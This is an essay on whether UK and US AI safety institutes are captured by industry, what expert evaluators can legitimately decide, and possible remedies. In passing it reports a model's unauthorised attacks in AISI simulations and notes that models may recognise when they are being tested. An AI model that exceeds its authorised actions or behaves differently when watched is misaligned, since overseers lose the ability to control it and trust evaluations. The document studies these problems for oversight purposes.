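Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control over the body meant to oversee it. AISI isn't a regulator, but people have worried about its capture from early on. The House of Lords committee report *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) recommended stronger governance and transparency at AISI and its parent department to guard against capture. IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus* quotes the committee's concern about "inadvertent regulatory capture and groupthink". It also reports that Ian Hogarth, then AISI's chair, saw a potential conflict of interest in letting private companies define the frontier.

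The case for capture rests on AISI's need for access, the number of early staff who came from AI companies, and the people who have moved from government to those companies. Matt Clifford, who had been Sunak's representative for the Bletchley summit, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026 and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public research funding agency. Onwurah's letter called this "a clear conflict of interest". The concern about ARIA is reasonable, but Clifford's move isn't evidence that anyone influenced a test at AISI.

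The best evidence against capture is that the institutes have published findings unwelcome to companies. Examples are the weak safeguards on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the conduct of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in the July incident, and GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks in AISI's simulations.

Reports that a model is very good at hacking are weaker evidence, because a company may welcome official confirmation that its product is powerful. CAISI's harsh findings on DeepSeek don't help either, because an American institute was already expected to be willing to criticise a Chinese company.

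These cases rule out complete capture of AISI by the companies it tests, but not a milder form in which testers publish some bad news and soften or hold back the rest, because outsiders can't see what AISI keeps private. A list of every completed test, with a reason for each withheld result, would do more to settle whether this happens than another published criticism.

The peers' other word, groupthink, fits the evidence better. AISI's early staff, its advisers and the companies' safety teams came largely from one research community. Even without pressure from any company, they could sincerely agree on which dangers matter and still miss the same things, and rules on conflicts of interest would not prevent that.

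The more serious worry for CAISI is control by its own government. Officials told it to pause publication, and the White House planned to take over its senior staff. AISI faces this risk too. Its parent, the Cabinet Office, belongs to a government that promotes AI for economic growth, so ministers could dislike a finding that a popular product is unsafe as much as the company would.

### What experts can decide

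One defence of the institutes is that concerns about their legitimacy should not matter much, because their questions are technical. Whether a model can break into a hardened network is a factual question, and voting on it would not produce a better answer. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that it is often rational to rely on experts whose reasoning we can't check, because other experts check it for us. Alvin Goldman later proposed ways for a layperson to choose between experts, such as looking at how they perform in debate with rivals, whether other experts agree with them, how often they have been right and whether they have conflicts of interest.

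Rost discusses both philosophers and concludes that these conditions break down at the frontier, but his argument is mainly about trusting an AI system, which has no community of equals to expose its mistakes. Goldman's criteria still work for AISI, which does respectably on them. AISI has rivals, and one of them, Irregular, reached a more cautious conclusion about GPT-6 Astra's hacking. AISI's record is mixed, since its hardest cyber range lasted a much shorter time than it expected. It has no commercial stake in the models, though it needs the companies' goodwill.

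Some limits apply to every evaluator. A test can show that a model has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one. Models may also recognise when they are being tested, a problem Rost calls "adversarial opacity". More disclosure by the company doesn't solve this, because even an evaluator with full access may be unable to tell how the model will behave in use. Even if AISI is the best available judge of such questions, it may still be wrong.

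Even perfect experts could settle only part of how to define AI risk. AISI's engineers can measure how far a model would help someone make a pathogen and, with more difficulty, how often it gives worse advice to one ethnic group than another. But they can't determine by experiment which harm should get the next ten researchers. That depends on how many people each harm affects, how badly, how likely it is and who ought to bear it, and only some of those are questions of fact. The democratic theorist Robert Dahl denied that superior knowledge gives anyone a right to rule, because democratic decisions carry an authority that doesn't come from competence.

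A defender could reply that extreme harms come first on almost any set of values, so these priorities are hardly controversial. This is a strong argument for testing for pathogen risks, which few critics want AISI to stop doing. It's a much weaker argument for excluding bias altogether, or for ranking fraud above it, as Kyle did.

The institutes' supporters and critics in Parliament draw much the same line between assessing what models can do and deciding which risks are acceptable. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee would leave that decision to elected government. *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* (Woollacott, 2026) describes frontier AI as a matter of national security but "also a question of democratic power". AISI has a good claim to say what a model can do, but a poor one to decide alone which harms count. In practice the two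 are hard to separate, because whoever designs a test constantly makes small value judgements, such as whether a model that needs several attempts has passed.

### Remedies and their costs

Statutory powers would address the weakness that Rost marked as failing. If the state could demand models and delay releases, it would no longer depend on companies' consent, and Parliament would have to state what the powers were for. The largest obstacle is that most leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British courts for many purposes, and a company could respond by launching later in Britain or not at all. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union. Britain had no frontier AI law, so its figure must have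 other causes. The gap between the two figures is only a rough indication of how many more releases stricter rules might delay or prevent, since the EU differs from Britain in other ways too. The separate regulator Ritchie proposes would reduce the risk that companies tell AISI less.

Public participation would help most with choosing which harms to prioritise. AISI could publish its planned priorities, with the share of staff assigned to each, and ask a randomly selected panel of citizens to respond before ministers approve them. The panel would need to hear from people who have lost money to AI fraud or a job to an algorithm, as well as from biologists, but would not need to judge a cyber range. This would take money and several months, and the panel could not see classified evidence. The delay matters less than it seems, because priorities change more slowly than models. The worst outcome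 would be for ministers to consult the panel and then ignore it, so they should have to explain publicly why they reject its advice.

Joint work with sector regulators, which the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed in 2024, would address harms that appear only when a system is in use. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, show why this is necessary in policing. A model's summary of an incident may look like a minor administrative aid until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether a child is in danger. A reviewer can spot an omission only by going back to the original material, which is the work the model was supposed to save. Results from one use also reveal little about the next, so each use needs its own evidence, which makes joint testing expensive. Regulators would need technical staff, who are already scarce, and AISI could support only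 a few such projects without neglecting frontier models.

Relins and Birks want police forces to pause their use of general-purpose AI until an independent body has that evidence. The body would need regulatory authority, concentrated expertise and independence from vendors, the police and the government. Of these, AISI has only the expertise. They warn that expertise is so scarce that the new body risks "becoming the only body positioned to evaluate those evaluations". To guard against this, they want it to publish its methods, findings and reasoning in enough detail for researchers, journalists and campaigners to challenge them.

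This warning applies to AISI now, especially in its work on weapons, where secrecy rules out much of the remedy. Several competing evaluators would be a better check there, if some had security clearance. Private firms already do part of this work, and the two institutes could repeat each other's secret tests. The drawbacks are duplicated effort, competition for the same few specialists, and more places from which a dangerous model or method could leak. Competition can also make tests easier to pass if companies choose their evaluators. A public body should therefore assign them, at least for the most serious risks.

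The easiest change would be to require AISI to report when developers refuse it access to models. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that the Commons science committee asked for something similar in 2024, when AISI could not get some models before release. The committee called on the next government to name any developer that had refused. Ministers could introduce the requirement without legislation. Twice a year, AISI could send Parliament a short list of the major models released in Britain, with the date it received each one and whether it could test the model with safeguards off.

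The duty would not force a company to cooperate, and a company could nominally comply by handing over a model two days before launch, so the dates matter. Ministers might also dislike the result. In September 2026, an accurate entry for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 would have had to record that AISI had not received the model and the White House had asked the company to wait.
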